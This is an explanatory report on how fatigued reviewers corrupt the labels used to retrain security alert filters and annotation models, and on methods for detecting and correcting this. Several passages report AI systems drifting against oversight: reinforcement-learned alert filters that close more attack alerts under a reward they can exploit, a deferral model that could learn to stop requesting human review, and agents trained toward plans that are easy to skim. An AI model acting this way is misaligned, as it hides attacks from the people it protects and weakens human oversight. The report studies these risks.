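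In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) introduced systematic errors into the labels of an image dataset. When the training and validation sets contained the same errors, models appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong. A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would score 100% on the validation set but be right only 75% of the time. Cook and Klawa describe the data and models only briefly, and Klawa works for a company that sells labelling services, so the experiment is better as an illustration of the distortion than as a measure of its usual size. They also cite a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, which estimated that an average of more than 3% of the labels in widely used test sets were wrong. Larger models sometimes appeared better than smaller ones on those sets because they had learnt to reproduce the errors.

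Testing on later data doesn't help if reviewers neglect the same alert types in both periods.

### No study of the whole chain

No published study appears to have measured a decline in reviewers' accuracy and then, in the same workplace, tracked its effect on the stored labels and on a retrained model's performance on real cases. The closest evidence is from Sophos, where Turcotte and colleagues traced two missed security events to mislabelled alerts but did not establish whether fatigue had caused the mislabelling.

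Few outsiders could study how unreliable labels affect a retrained model. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues found that the security literature had only partly put the retraining loop into practice. Some commercial products feed analysts' decisions back into their detectors, but their makers keep the method secret. The survey warns of "suppression drift" and of blind spots that attackers could control, and calls for an auditable feedback process.

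A security centre could test the most important link, between the decline in labelling and the model's performance, without deploying anything. It would train one model on labels that analysts assigned in the first two hours of their shifts and another on labels from the last two, with the same number of labels and mix of alert types in each. It would then test both models on attacks that investigators had confirmed independently. If the late-shift model missed more attacks, the decline in labelling had affected it. Having analysts handle the alerts in random order would make it unlikely that differences between early and late alerts explained the result. Confirmed attacks are so rare, as Yang and colleagues found, that a realistic test would probably have to replay simulated attacks through the detector.

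## Detecting and correcting unreliable labels

Confirmed attacks are too rare to show whether a reviewer's accuracy is falling, so an organisation has to test reviewers in other ways. It can plant cases with known answers, show a reviewer the same case twice, or ask a second person to label the case independently. Labelling time is a poor substitute for these checks, since students who labelled Setswana tweets spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the rest. Engineers can use the error rates estimated from the checks to correct the stored labels or change how the model learns from them.

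### Known-answer items

Airports routinely use known-answer items to measure their screeners' accuracy. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button if she suspects a threat. The screen immediately shows whether the software had added one. If so, she examines the bag again with the added image removed.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They asked how many planted images it takes to compare screeners fairly, given that some images are much harder than others. With about 100 images each, 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them, provided the average screener caught fewer than 90% of the images. They recommend that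 this share be at least 80%, and ideally over 90%, before a score has consequences for anyone's job. By their formula, reaching 80% would take about 170 images per screener, and reaching 90% about 390.

Screeners' scores also predicted the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is good evidence that planted items can measure real detection. But every planted item at this airport was a threat, so the scores measure only sensitivity. Measuring specificity would also require known harmless items.

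Finding out whether accuracy falls during a shift requires enough items early and late to rule out luck. Suppose a security centre wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of items in each condition:

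n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The centre therefore needs about 200 known attacks early in shifts and another 200 late. Detecting a smaller decline takes far more, about 680 in each period for a fall to 85% and 3,800 for a fall to 88%. The early decline may well be that small. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study of airport screeners whose hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. It dropped by 2% at first, then declined faster as the shift went on.

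Few security centres could collect this much data quickly. If an analyst handles 12 alerts an hour and 3% of them are planted, she sees fewer than one planted attack, on average, in the first two hours of a shift. Collecting 200 answers from those early hours would take about 280 shifts, or 28 working days for a team of ten. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent and that early and late items are equally hard. Each analyst should therefore see items in both periods, in random order, so that a few weak analysts or difficult attacks don't distort the comparison.

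### When reviewers recognise the test

A reviewer who spots a planted item may review it more carefully than her other work. Suppose she recognises half of the planted attacks and labels all of those correctly, but catches only 80% of the rest. Her measured sensitivity is then 90%, which hides the ten-point fall in the calculation above.

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted items. Buser and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which screeners judged about a third of the projected images to be unrealistic. Items also repeat. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every object from four angles, and it replaced at least 10% of the images a year. The average screener saw about 1,650 planted images over the four years, so she probably saw many objects more than once. Reviewers can also share what they learn. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks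 on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding crowd workers can exploit the limited number of known-answer items.

Analysts working through a security queue might recognise a replayed attack because it names a server that the company has retired or an employee who has left. Engineers can update such details, use many different attacks and drop each one after a few uses. They also have to keep planted alerts out of the training data and out of running counts such as AACT's, or the test will change the detector.

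Planting threats raises the share of threats in the queue, which may itself help reviewers notice them. Airports plant threats partly for this reason. The measured sensitivity therefore applies to a queue with planted items, and could fall if the organisation removed them.

Openly marked known-answer items can be used to teach labellers, but they can't show how people behave when they think nobody is checking. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* tested several common quality-control methods on workers who drew boxes around objects in images. Workers became less accurate on images that needed more effort. The only method that improved quality was to mark some known-answer items openly and give workers regular feedback on them.

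### Repeats and second labels

Hidden repeats test a reviewer's consistency without anyone needing to know the right answer. If a reviewer's mistakes are random, someone who is right 90% of the time will answer a repeated case the same way 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). At 80% accuracy, that falls to 68%. But a reviewer who closes every alert about email forwarding is consistent and still misses every theft. She may also repeat an answer because she remembers it. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) assumes that two judgements of the same object by one person are too closely related to count as separate evidence, unless she has judged many others in between. Repeats are therefore better for detecting a change in a reviewer's standards than for measuring her accuracy.

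A second label from someone who can't see the first can expose a reviewer's consistent mistakes, but when true alerts are rare, finding each mistake takes many second labels. In the earlier SOC example, reviewers wrongly closed nine true alerts out of 9,508 closures. A colleague who rechecked closures at random would read more than 1,000, on average, for each mistake she could find. Sampling more heavily from high-scoring or unfamiliar alerts would find mistakes sooner, but engineers would need to allow for the uneven sampling when they calculate error rates.

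### The Dawid-Skene method

When two reviewers disagree, someone has to decide which label to keep. Taking a majority vote treats a careful reviewer and a careless one as equals. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates each person's error rates and the true answers together, originally for answers recorded from patients, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to combine labels of people's emotions in videos, describes the steps:

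1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate each annotator's error rates as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use the error rates to estimate the true answers again, giving more weight to reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose analysts A, B and C each label the same 2,000 alerts, half of them true. A is fresh and has a sensitivity of 90%. B and C are at the end of long shifts and have a sensitivity of 50%. All three have a specificity of 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The method uses only the first two columns of this table:

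| Who escalated the alert | Alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 226 | 225 |
| A and one other | 468 | 450 |
| Only A | 306 | 225 |
| B and C, but not A | 34 | 25 |
| Only B or only C | 212 | 50 |
| Nobody | 754 | 25 |

A majority vote labels 728 alerts as true, including 700 of the 1,000 that really are true. Measured against that vote, A seems to have a specificity of only 76%, because B and C outvoted her on 306 alerts, most of which were true. B and C seem to have a sensitivity of 68%. With these estimates, the method assigns a 22% chance of being true to an alert that only A escalated.

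In the next round, each of those 306 alerts counts as 0.22 of a true alert and 0.78 of a false one. This lowers the estimated sensitivity of B and C to 62%, so their dismissals count for less. After many rounds, the estimates settle at the analysts' real error rates, because these invented counts fit the model exactly. The chance that an alert escalated only by A is true is now

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

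If engineers label an alert as true whenever its chance of being true is above 50%, they find 925 of the 1,000 true alerts instead of 700, but the number of false alerts labelled true rises from 28 to 109. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for cases like this, where annotators have different patterns of error. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which accounts for some cases being harder than others. In GLAD, the chance of a correct answer depends on the annotator's ability multiplied by how easy the case is, so even a good annotator does little better than guessing on a very hard case.

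Estimating annotators' accuracy on yes-or-no labels without outside information requires at least three annotators. Their answers form eight patterns, whose shares provide seven independent figures, just enough to estimate the base rate and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity. Two annotators provide only three figures, too few for the five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, and used 400 human-labelled items to set the starting estimates.

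However, most alerts in a working queue get only one response, so there is nothing to compare it with. A centre that wants to use the method has to pay several people to label the same sample of alerts.

### When error rates change during a shift

A single error rate for each analyst averages over changes in her accuracy during a shift. The simplest remedy is to treat analyst B's labels from hours one and two and her labels from hours seven and eight as the work of two annotators. Suppose B's sensitivity is 90% early and 50% late, her specificity is always 90%, and an alert has a 10% chance of being true before she reads it. If she closes the alert, that chance falls to about 1% early in her shift but only to about 6% late in her shift, which might justify a second look.

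Splitting the data leaves fewer labels for each estimate. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) warns that the basic method may produce an estimate that someone is perfect or incompetent from just one label. Engineers commonly address this by starting from a typical value. If they start with the equivalent of ten earlier answers, eight of them correct, one more correct answer raises the estimate from 80% to 82% instead of setting it to 100%.

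Simpson and colleagues let each person's error rates change slightly after every label instead of dividing time into blocks. Their model uses both earlier and later labels to estimate the rates at each point. They applied it to volunteers who judged whether objects in astronomical images might be exploding stars. Many volunteers' error rates drifted steadily in one direction, and a few changed suddenly. The four volunteers shown in the paper had each classified more than 20,000 images, so the longer trends are unlikely to be chance. These trends could still reflect new instructions or a different mix of images, and the study did not test for fatigue.

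A model of gradual change also fits fatigue poorly, because a night's rest can reverse it. An analyst's last label on Monday and first on Tuesday are adjacent in the sequence, so the model would estimate that she starts Tuesday nearly as tired as she finished Monday. Adding hours on shift as a variable would avoid this.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the Dawid-Skene method assumes annotators' mistakes are unrelated for a given true answer. In the example above, alerts that nobody escalated have about a 3% chance of being true. If the queue also contained 100 thefts by email forwarding, and all three analysts always closed such alerts, the thefts would fall into this group and the method would wrongly label every one false. Adding ten more analysts with the same habit would make the method assign these alerts an even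 lower chance of being true.

The method learns from analysts' disagreements, so it fails when they miss the same attacks, perhaps because they follow the same bad instruction, distrust the same detector or see the same suggestion on the screen. Fatigue alone doesn't cause this failure, because three tired analysts who miss different attacks will still contradict one another. Letting error rates vary with time doesn't help if all the analysts share a habit throughout the shift. Known-answer items can reveal the habit, but only if they include the type of alert the analysts neglect.

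### Correcting the training loss

Engineers who know the error rates can keep the noisy labels and change the training instead. A model learns by reducing its loss, a penalty for predictions that don't match the labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to correct the loss. One of them, forward correction, adjusts the model's prediction for the known error rates before comparing it with the label. Suppose reviewers have a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%, and the model gives a login a 60% chance of being an attack. By the noise formula, such logins should get a positive label 26% of the time, so the prediction adds no extra penalty when 26% of their labels are positive.

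Backward correction reweights each label so that the average penalty matches what correct labels would give. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.35 here, so each positive label counts for much more. As reviewers get closer to guessing, the divisor approaches zero and a few labels can dominate training. Forward correction avoids this division and usually worked better in the experiments.

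The researchers changed labels in several data sets and measured accuracy on correctly labelled data. The table shows results for forward correction using the true error rates and using rates estimated from the noisy labels.

| Data and wrong labels | No correction | True rates | Estimated rates | No added errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: 40% of one class, 5% of the other | 71.4% | 84.7% | 84.2% | 87.8% |
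| Handwritten digits: 60% of some digits | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% | 97.9% |
| Photographs in 100 classes: 60% of every class | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% | 68.5% |

The film review test is the most like an alert queue, because it has two possible labels and one kind of error is much more common. Its labels are like those of a reviewer with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, although true cases are much rarer in an alert queue. In the other two tests, most labels in the affected classes were wrong, yet correction using the true error rates recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. When the error rates were estimated, correction recovered about a quarter of the loss for digits, and for photographs it did slightly worse than no correction.

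To estimate the rates, the team first trained a model on the noisy labels. It then found the cases that the model most confidently assigned to each class and assumed that they really belonged there. If the model predicts a positive label for 40% of alerts that are certainly attacks, the reviewers' sensitivity must be 40%. The estimate would be too low if even the most suspicious alerts were attacks only half the time. If reviewers also labelled 5% of harmless alerts positive, the model would predict a positive label for 22.5% of the most suspicious alerts, and engineers would mistake this for the reviewers' sensitivity.

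The model's predictions will be too low if engineers overestimate sensitivity and too high if they underestimate it. Suppose the true sensitivity is 40%. If engineers assume 80%, the model estimates a 28% chance of an attack for the login whose actual chance is 60%. If they assume 30%, it estimates 84%. Measuring sensitivity with 200 planted attacks still leaves considerable uncertainty. If the measured sensitivity is 40%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%. Across that range, the corrected estimate for this login would fall from 75% to 50%.

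The correction can also go wrong if it uses one average rate for the whole day. Suppose sensitivity is 90% by day and 40% at night, and engineers use 65% for both. For a login with a 60% chance of being an attack, the corrected estimate is 85% by day and 35% at night, so the bias from fatigue remains. Separate rates for day and night would fix this, but *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes error rates that differ from case to case as a harder problem.

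A small set of reliable labels may improve accuracy more than a correction for label noise. Patrini and colleagues also used a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on 50,000 carefully checked labels alone gave 75.2%, and combining the two gave 80.4%.

### ConceptRM

Engineers can also replace suspicious labels before training. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021), such methods often change correct labels to wrong ones and then treat the wrong labels as correct for the rest of the training. In *ConceptRM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced suspicious labels in feedback on automated code review, using a small set of expert labels to guide the changes.

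At a large internet company, an AI agent reads proposed changes to software and comments on possible problems. Developers can accept a comment, reject it or ignore it. Many of the comments are wrong or trivial, so the company wants a filter to withhold them. But under deadline pressure, developers often ignore comments that they should have accepted. The team used about 75,000 comments, a third from each category, and built the filter as follows:

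1. Senior engineers labelled 100 other comments, 50 good and 50 poor, with three engineers judging each one.
2. The team made six training sets. Half of each consisted of rejected comments, labelled poor. The other half, labelled good, combined accepted comments with ignored ones, whose share rose from 0% to 50% in steps of ten points.
3. It trained a language model on each set. The more ignored comments a model had learnt to call good, the more reluctant it was to call anything poor.
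4. It tested combinations of these models on the experts' 100 comments. In one version, a comment counted as poor only if every model in the combination agreed. In the other, a majority was enough. The best combination had the highest ratio of poor comments withheld to good comments withheld, as long as it withheld at least 40% of the poor ones.
5. That combination relabelled all of the developers' feedback.
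6. The team trained the final filter on a balanced sample of the new labels.

The researchers tested the filters on 1,000 comments from the company and 1,000 from public GitHub projects. Experts had judged half of each set to be good. They also repeated the procedure with 1,000 expert-labelled comments to guide it.

| Filter | Company: poor withheld | Company: good withheld | GitHub: poor withheld | GitHub: good withheld |
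|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language model, no training | 31.0% | 12.8% | 30.6% | 9.8% |
| Trained on raw feedback | 73.0% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 39.2% |
| ConceptRM, 100 expert labels, unanimous | 50.8% | 15.8% | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| ConceptRM, 100 expert labels, majority | 51.2% | 16.8% | 51.8% | 16.2% |
| ConceptRM, 1,000 expert labels, unanimous | 48.2% | 13.0% | 42.4% | 9.6% |
| ConceptRM, 1,000 expert labels, majority | 56.6% | 18.8% | 56.8% | 18.0% |

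With 1,000 expert labels and a unanimous vote, ConceptRM withheld about as many good comments as the untrained model but more of the poor ones. The filter trained on raw feedback withheld even more poor comments, but also over a third of the good ones. Which filter is better depends on how much harm is done by withholding a good comment. At the rates in the company's tests, if 100 of 1,000 comments were good, the unanimous filter would withhold 13 of them, and 16% of the remaining comments would be good. The raw-feedback filter would withhold 35 good comments, and 21% of the remaining comments would be good. If one of the good comments describes a serious security flaw, the raw-feedback filter's shorter list may not be worth the risk of missing it.

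The relabelling changed a large share of the developers' rejections. These figures come from the versions guided by 100 expert labels:

| Developer's response | Relabelled good, unanimous | Relabelled poor, unanimous | Relabelled good, majority | Relabelled poor, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 96.1% | 3.9% | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| Rejected | 69.8% | 30.2% | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Ignored | 84.4% | 15.6% | 76.4% | 23.6% |

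The method deliberately calls doubtful comments good, so the result doesn't show that developers were wrong about 70% of the comments they rejected. A combination qualified if it recognised at least 40% of poor comments, which means it could overturn up to 60% of correct rejections. The result also depends heavily on the voting rule, even for the same developers and comments. Yu and colleagues interpret the figures for ignored comments as a sign that silence often means tacit acceptance, but that conclusion is partly built into the method, because five of the six training sets labelled some ignored comments good.

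Having only 100 expert labels limited how well the team could choose a combination of models. Only 50 of the labelled comments were good, so each one wrongly withheld changed the measured rate by two percentage points. If a combination withheld five of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. There are 63 possible combinations of six models, or 126 with two voting rules, and the team also compared versions saved at different points in training. The winner's score was therefore probably due in part to luck. The team measured the final results on separate test sets, which removes the effect of that luck, but it may still have passed over a better combination. Yu and colleagues call the benefit of 1,000 expert labels marginal, but with a unanimous vote, the extra labels reduced the share of good GitHub comments withheld from 13.8% to 9.6%. They also reduced the share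 of poor comments withheld.

ConceptRM shows that engineers can get a better filter from unreliable feedback, whatever made the feedback unreliable. It doesn't measure reviewers' fatigue directly. The data don't include how long developers had been working or how many comments they had already read, and the study didn't test whether they paid more attention after the filter removed some comments.

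### Flagging errors as they occur

A label is often easier to fix while the annotator still has the case in front of her. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber AI Solutions that checks annotators' work as they write. In the paper's example, annotators write conversations that must follow a client's instructions. A language model first divides the instructions into separate rules. Ordinary code then checks formatting, such as the number of words in a message. A small language model checks simple content rules, such as whether the first message includes a greeting, and a larger one checks subjective rules, such as whether the tone is professional. Half of the checks finish within 2.3 seconds.

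The team tested the system on artificial conversations, each of which broke one rule.

| Type of rule | Share of flags that were right | Share of errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 100% |
| Simple content | 91% | 82% |
| Subjective | 40% | 88% |

During a month of real use, annotators accepted 82% of the flags and fixed the errors. Malreddy and colleagues describe the other 18% as false positives, but this relies on the annotators' judgement. A tired annotator might dismiss a correct flag, or follow a wrong one because that is easier than disputing it. On the artificial conversations, only 62% to 67% of flags were right, depending on the simulated annotator's skill. Real work may have involved more formatting errors, which would explain the higher acceptance rate, but automation bias could also have raised it.

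The acceptance rate doesn't show how much the labels improved. The study had no comparison group, and Malreddy and colleagues acknowledge that interface changes, annotators' growing experience and differences between projects might have affected the result. An annotator can also accept every flag and still leave errors that the system didn't detect.

The flags are alerts too, so they can cause the unreliable labelling they are meant to correct. If the test results apply to annotators' everyday work, about six in ten flags about subjective rules will be wrong, and annotators may learn to dismiss the correct ones too. To limit alert fatigue, the system presents its flags as suggestions that annotators can ignore. The 82% is an average for the month, so it doesn't show whether people responded differently in the last week than in the first. Planting a few flags known to be correct or incorrect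 throughout the month would show whether annotators were still judging each flag or had started to accept or dismiss them by habit.

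## Reducing the load on reviewers

Planting known cases, collecting second labels and relabelling old alerts all take skilled people's time, and a centre whose queue is too long has little to spare. Engineers can also try to prevent bad labels, usually by giving reviewers fewer alerts to judge. Each method in the table risks losing true alerts in a different way.

| Method | What it saves | What it may miss |
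|---|---|---|
| Raising the alert threshold | Every review below the new threshold | True alerts with low scores |
| Grouping duplicates | All but one review in each group | A true alert grouped with false ones |
| Filtering with a model | Reviews of the alerts the model closes | Attacks that resemble normal activity |
| Sending only uncertain cases to people | Reviews of cases the model finds easy | The model's confident mistakes |
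| Assigning cases to rested reviewers | Errors, but no reviews | Cases that need a tired expert's knowledge |

### Raising the threshold or ranking the queue

Raising an alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes every alert that scores in between, whether true or false. Reviewers then no longer label those alerts.

A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee a manageable workload. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) set thresholds on simulated data so that detectors would raise at most ten false alerts a day. In seven new simulations, each of the better detectors exceeded that limit two to four times.

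Analysts can instead rank the queue and read from the top until their time runs out. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking formula on eight sets of alerts. An alert scores higher if its detection rule has a high severity level, or if the same machine triggers many alerts or several different rules at about the same time. Rare and irregular alerts also score higher, although neither rarity nor irregularity worked better than chance by itself. The formula doesn't learn from analysts' decisions, so their mistakes can't corrupt it.

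If analysts have time for only a tenth of the queue, the formula can help them choose which alerts to review. In a set of 9,186 alerts, its top tenth contained 43 of the 44 true ones, while ranking by severity alone would have kept about 29. In a set of 1,819 alerts, the formula kept 50 of the 51 true ones, compared with about eight for severity.

These results probably overstate how well the formula works. Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth came from a real company, but the researchers staged the attack there too. True alerts made up 0.5% and 3% of the two sets above, far more than the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues found. Uetz and colleagues left out the set most like a real queue, which had two true alerts among about 130,000, because its results would have been unstable. The formula also ranks attacks higher when they set off several alerts,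 so a quiet intrusion that triggers one minor rule would rank near the bottom.

The formula uses alerts that arrive after the one it scores, so a one-hour window delays each score by about half an hour. When the researchers limited it to earlier alerts, the average chance that a true alert outranked a false one fell from 92% to 75%. They did not test the ranking with analysts, so they couldn't show whether people label a shorter queue more carefully.

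### Grouping duplicates

If 40 alerts report the same failed backup, an analyst can close them all with one decision and save 39 reviews. But if she is wrong, the database may store 40 wrong labels, and retraining will count them as 40 separate pieces of evidence. Engineers can prevent this overcounting by storing one label for the group or giving each copy a weight of 1/40.

How the software defines a duplicate also matters. If it groups file transfers by account and ignores the destination, 39 transfers to the usual backup server could hide one transfer to an intruder. Keeping every original alert inside the group lets someone check them later.

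### Filtering alerts with a language model

Canale's November 2026 study tested whether language models could close false alerts before analysts saw them. He simulated a company of 200 people with 343 devices, whose systems produced about 415,000 events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. Ordinary software combined suspicious events into alerts. A language model then read each alert, with up to 25 of the events behind it, and could close it as benign if it reported a confidence of at least 0.7.

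The scored part of the main test covered a day and a half and 73 attacks. The table shows how many of those attacks still had an alert in the analysts' queue after two of Google's models read the alerts.

| Filter | False alerts a day | Attacks in the queue | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 39 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 | 0.37 |
| Flash-lite with a limit on closing | 7.3 | 28 | 0.38 |

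Both models removed about 90% of the false alerts from the queue. But flash-lite also removed every alert for 17 attacks, and Gemini 4 did the same for 12. In a retraining loop, those attack alerts could enter the database labelled "benign".

The limit allowed flash-lite to close an alert only if the model reported at least 0.9 confidence and the alert's precalculated risk score was below 0.9. This recovered six of the 17 lost attacks. The model was confidently wrong about the other 11, and their risk scores were too low to stop it from closing the alerts.

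The limit let through 4.6 more false alerts a day, or about seven over the whole test. That is roughly one extra false alert for each recovered attack, which is an excellent trade-off. However, the simulation contained about 49 attacks a day. If a real centre recovered one attack every two months this way, it would receive about 280 extra false alerts for each one.

A limit based on confidence is also useless if the model always reports the same confidence. Canale trained smaller models for the same task, and they reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer.

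A better system limited in advance which alerts the model could decide. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts, as did certain rare and severe signals. In three simulations, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and only 25 of those depended on Gemini 4's answer. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25, and false alerts fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three later simulations, it missed four attacks. The detectors found only 17% of attacks whose types Canale had added after tuning the rules, compared with 88% of other attacks.

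Duplicate alerts explain part of this success. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks in the first three simulations, but each of those attacks had another alert on a linked person or device. Grouping related alerts first could remove this protection, because one wrong closure would dismiss the whole group. Canale says a real centre would need to merge alerts to keep the queue short, but he did not test the effect.

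Further training made one alert filter worse. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts that excluded ten attack types, and it wrongly closed 36% of alerts about those types. He then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, in six separate runs, and the resulting models wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of those alerts.

The reward may have encouraged this. A model earned one point for closing a false alert and nothing for sending it to a person. It lost one point for closing an attack and earned half a point for sending it. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, closing it pays when

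(1 − p) − p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

The model therefore gained by closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, but most centres would want a person to read it. This explanation is Canale's hypothesis. His training labels were all correct, so wrong labels from tired reviewers would be an additional problem.

### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A model can decide the easy cases and send the rest to a reviewer. The simplest method sends every case where the model's uncertainty exceeds a limit. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduces a data set on fraud, notes that this ignores how accurate the reviewer will be. If a model gets about 70% of a difficult type of case right and a tired reviewer gets about 60%, sending those cases to the reviewer adds errors. Learning-to-defer methods compare the model's expected accuracy with the reviewer's before choosing, but many ignore how many cases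 a reviewer has time to handle.

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, designed a system called learning to defer with human feedback, or L2DHF. It handles each alert in three steps:

1. A group of four classifiers assigns a priority, from critical to normal.
2. If an analyst has already judged an identical alert, the system reuses that judgement.
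3. Otherwise, a second model either accepts the priority or sends the alert to an analyst, whose answer also trains this model.

When the second model requests a review, it loses five points if the analyst agrees with the classifiers, since the review changed nothing. If the analyst corrects the priority, the model gains nine points for a critical alert, one for a normal alert, and values in between for the rest. Accepting the priority without a review scores zero. For a single decision, requesting a review therefore has a positive expected score if the chance that the classifiers are wrong exceeds 5/14 (about 36%) for a critical alert or 5/6 (about 83%) for a normal one.

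The researchers simulated 12 weeks of work with about 400 alerts an hour, drawn from two public data sets of network attacks. One simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, and each review took 1 to 4.5 minutes. On the first data set, alerts sent to the analyst fell from 16 an hour early on to 10 at the end. On the second, they stayed at 13 an hour.

L2DHF gave the wrong priority to 197 critical alerts in the first data set. A simpler method, which asked the analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed, got 1,154 wrong. In the second data set, the simpler method left 21 critical alerts labelled normal, the same number as the classifiers alone. Presumably at least three classifiers had agreed on the wrong answer each time, so the method didn't ask the analyst about those alerts.

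The headline result for the second data set is that every alert L2DHF labelled critical was critical. But the analyst's time ran out so often that the second model handled only 63% of the alerts in that category. The rest kept the classifiers' priority, which was correct about 62% of the time. Across both groups, the priority was correct about 86% of the time, still well above the simpler method's 60%. Ndichu and colleagues say the paper does not disclose what it compared L2DHF with, but the paper names three alternatives.

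The bigger weakness is that the simulated analyst never made a mistake, because the researchers used the data sets' correct answers as feedback. If a real analyst got tired and accepted every priority without checking, the second model would lose five points each time and learn to stop requesting reviews. Managers would see fewer reviews and might conclude that the system had become more efficient.

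Step 2 would spread her mistakes further, since one wrong judgement would apply to every identical alert that followed. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that analysts make more errors under mental strain and that their system has no way to revise stored judgements. They suggest having several analysts confirm a judgement before it is stored, or having experts audit the stored judgements.

### Choosing a rested reviewer

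Most learning-to-defer methods assume that a person is equally reliable all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, propose using each person's recent results to predict how reliable they will be on the next case. This requires someone to establish quickly which answers were right. Planted alerts could help, but an analyst who sees fewer than one planted attack in two hours would provide very few results to predict from.

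*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers a related problem where people come and go, their reliability changes, and the system gets feedback only on the option it chose. If analyst A handles an alert, nobody learns whether analyst B would have done better.

In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated a system that chooses an annotator for each case based on past accuracy, mood and fatigue. She tested it on five public data sets, including wine ratings and handwritten digits. Accounting for mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors and, to a lesser extent, improved the trained model's accuracy.

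The thesis assumes a fatigue effect rather than measuring it. Mortágua set fatigue to worsen simulated annotators' performance by 2% in some tests and 4% in others. A system that accounts for this built-in penalty should be able to avoid some of it. The results show that the idea can work if people tire in the assumed way and their employer knows how tired they are, but not how much accuracy a real workplace would gain.

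Diverting alerts from tired reviewers can overload the rested ones. Suppose ten analysts share 120 alerts an hour, so each alert gets five minutes. If four analysts are near the end of their shifts and receive none, the other six have only three minutes per alert. A centre could give late-shift analysts simpler work, such as documenting known scanners, but it would still need enough people to cover the queue. Breaks don't require estimating anyone's fatigue, and the evidence for them is better, though it comes from radiology.

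### Supporting reviewers' judgement

Even with a shorter queue, reviewers still need to examine what they approve. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising automated systems weakens the attention and skills that supervision requires. They focus mainly on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask a person to approve some of the steps.

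The paper also describes how retraining could discourage careful review. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because its explanation reads smoothly. If developers treat that approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure this feedback loop.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. Reviewers would record their own answer before seeing the system's, and at risky moments they would answer a short question, such as what evidence would change their mind. Agents would act without approval within set limits and present related actions together. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate tasks, and have people practise the work without AI. They would also plant known errors and give a break or retraining to anyone who missed them.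 Nobody would review work if they stood to benefit from its approval, and employers would drop output targets that reward quick approvals.

Most of the evidence the paper cites concerns the problem rather than how to solve it. In 1983 Bainbridge described how automation leaves operators out of practice when they most need to intervene. More recent research found that experienced programmers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also cites early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity, but this doesn't show that they label alerts less accurately.

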